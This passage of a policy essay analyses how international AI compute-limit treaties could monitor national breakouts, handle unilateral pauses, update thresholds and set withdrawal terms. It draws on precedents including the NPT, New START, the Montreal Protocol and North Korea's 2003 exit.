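Monitoring can also deter a breakout without being likely to stop one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% with a 12-month window, monitors would need to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that thinks its rival might misjudge the odds, or that a single successful breakout would be fatal, would want far more assurance than this deal provides.

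A breakout counts as successful in the model once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass that level and still lose the race, because the leader would restart after three years and reach the most advanced AI first. The result therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance for disabling a rival's programme.

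Gan also leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspections will reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. I put little weight on the exact figure of month 18.9, and more on the broader conclusion that if compute keeps growing, monitoring that was good enough when the agreement was signed will become too slow, even if both countries have complied perfectly.

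### A country that pauses alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's answer is 12 months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, and copying slows down as the gap closes. If copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month and the follower's own research adds *a*, the time to catch a leader that has stopped is

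ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

If copying initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the lag suggests. This quantifies the earlier point that a follower has less to copy when the leader pauses. But Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and used it to infer that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The model shows that the two figures are consistent, but that isn't evidence that either is right.

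In the same scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length does little better, cutting it to 27%, but an agreement allows the pause to last longer. A two-year mutual pause cuts the risk to 7%, whereas a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after one year.

These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower carries on to that point at its own risk, the lone pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, against 99% with no pause. Even if the danger does end with the first country, the risk is 71% if the leader spends the 12 months serving customers instead of doing safety research.

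In this model, some domestic rules are worse than having none. A ceiling on monthly risk raises global risk from 80% to 97%. It lowers the danger from the leader's own models, but it slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This is the strongest version of the argument that strict national rules need an agreement with rivals, though it rests on the same invented scenario.

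### Reviewing and adjusting the limits

If the response window shrinks, monitoring rules have to tighten. In Gan's example, a system that takes ten months to detect a breakout is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months. Negotiators could write a schedule of stricter detection standards into the treaty, or set an earlier date for restarting.

They could also leave such changes to regular reviews, but reviews often fail. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Its 191 parties review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted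 on criticising Iran in the final text and Iran refused. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement to improve the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The NPT survived because its main obligations don't depend on the reviews. But a compute limit grows weaker whenever the parties fail to update it. Five years between reviews would also be longer than the whole pause in Gan's model.

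The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure. Its members can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The change binds every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

Voting does not help when two countries control an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets governments change its training limits after it takes effect, but only if the United States and China both agree. Either country could therefore block a change to a limit that had become too loose.

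Negotiators could reverse that default by having the limit fall automatically each year unless both countries voted to stop it. The right rate is hard to choose. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year while training became 60 times as efficient each year, the limit would be 400 times too high after two years. If it fell too fast, it would ban harmless work and give both governments a reason to leave.

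### Deciding when restraint should end

Governments may also want to raise a limit because safety research has succeeded or they have come to doubt the danger. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one, and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

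Finke then graded several conditions that could trigger a relaxation.

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
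| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Lifting the limits once AI is safe enough would track risk best, but this condition has little precedent and no agreed definition. An expert council could make that judgment, but a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts. Counting incidents is simpler, though someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A lack of incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

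Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

This gives negotiators time to learn, but if they deadlock, the agreement will probably end. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposal and then decline to extend the agreement. Finke notes that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing for a rapid restart, which is a form of the last-round problem.

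### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would respect the numerical limits.

In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. His government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

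American officials had come to think that the treaty covered the wrong things, because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in its place, but China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December, the United States had opened no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

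An AI agreement could run into the same trouble sooner, if a third country's developers caught up or if inference came to matter more than training. A fixed term lets governments correct such mistakes, and it may persuade a cautious government to sign. But it also lets a government end the treaty by not renewing it, without giving notice or reasons.

The limits may have outlasted the treaty for a while. Liang reports that six days after it expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country was still observing them and would continue to as long as the United States did. This arrangement is self-enforcing but has no legal force, and it is fragile because neither side has inspectors to confirm what the other is doing.

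### How much notice a leaver should give

Finke would also let a state withdraw before the five years end if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Most arms control treaties have such a clause, but the notice they require varies widely.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea, disputed |
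| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| START (1991) | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | One year | United States, twice |

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for an AI treaty. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. According to a study Finke cites, 28% of 86 international agreements had notice periods of about that length or shorter.

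The argument makes sense for a threat from outside, but it is weaker when a member leaves and the others remain. All members would stay bound during the four months, which should prevent a head start, but the departing member could have begun building before it gave notice. Its rivals would have to start from nothing and might need up to a year.

Even without an exit clause, a state can leave a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if all the parties consent, or if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, though the test is strict. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But the number of states able to build it is more likely to grow, so negotiators will probably need an exit clause.

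### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear accounts and asked to see two more sites, it gave three months' notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice that June, just before the period ended. On 10 January 2003, it announced its withdrawal, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served almost all of its notice a decade earlier.

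The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal is meant to give the Security Council time to deal with any threat to peace. By North Korea's count, the Council had one day, according to CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal*. Most governments assumed that a new notice period would end on 10 April, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). China held up a critical statement on 8 April. The Council met the next day, and its members expressed concern but took no action. Japan said that North Korea was still bound by the treaty because it hadn't followed the procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

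Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains why nobody could settle the matter. The treaty lets each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and gives no one the power to judge whether it decided in good faith. Ignoring the notice period was a breach, but didn't necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. A valid withdrawal would also end North Korea's inspection agreement, which lasted only as long as North Korea was a party to the treaty.

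Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares this with the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which freed the United States to build missile defences. The United States left before doing what the treaty banned, whereas North Korea left after breaking its obligations. Ahlström found neither country's explanation persuasive and saw no negative consequences for either. The Security Council later imposed sanctions on North Korea for nuclear and missile tests it carried out after 2003, not for the withdrawal. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and in May 2026 it said its status as a nuclear-armed state would not change, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026).

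An AI treaty with the same notice period could fail in the same way, because a state that has already broken out of the treaty's limits has no reason to wait. Negotiators could make an abrupt exit less attractive by requiring that inspectors stay until the notice period ends and that the departing state keep accepting monitoring of any chips it obtained through the treaty. Other members would still have to enforce those terms against a state that had just shown little regard for them.

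### How national rules keep up

National AI rules have the same measurement problem. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Like the other laws that *Beyond Training* compared, California's law also sets no requirements for inference.

Unlike the parties to an international agreement, California and the EU can update their thresholds without a rival's consent. California's legislature meets every year and can change the state's threshold by majority vote, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's without a new law. A company that dislikes the change can't opt out by giving four months' notice.

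When legislators can't agree on how to revise a law, the old version normally stays in force, even if it is outdated, whereas New START ended because two governments did nothing. Lawmakers can also give a law an end date. Congress limited its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles to ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

In the United States, a treaty can be harder to enter than to leave. Ratifying one takes two thirds of the senators voting, but President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. Congress could make an AI treaty more durable by writing its training limit into an ordinary law, which a president can't repeal alone. The limit would still bind American companies if a president left the treaty. But China would no longer have to follow the limit, so Congress would have to decide, before China caught up, whether to keep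 it.
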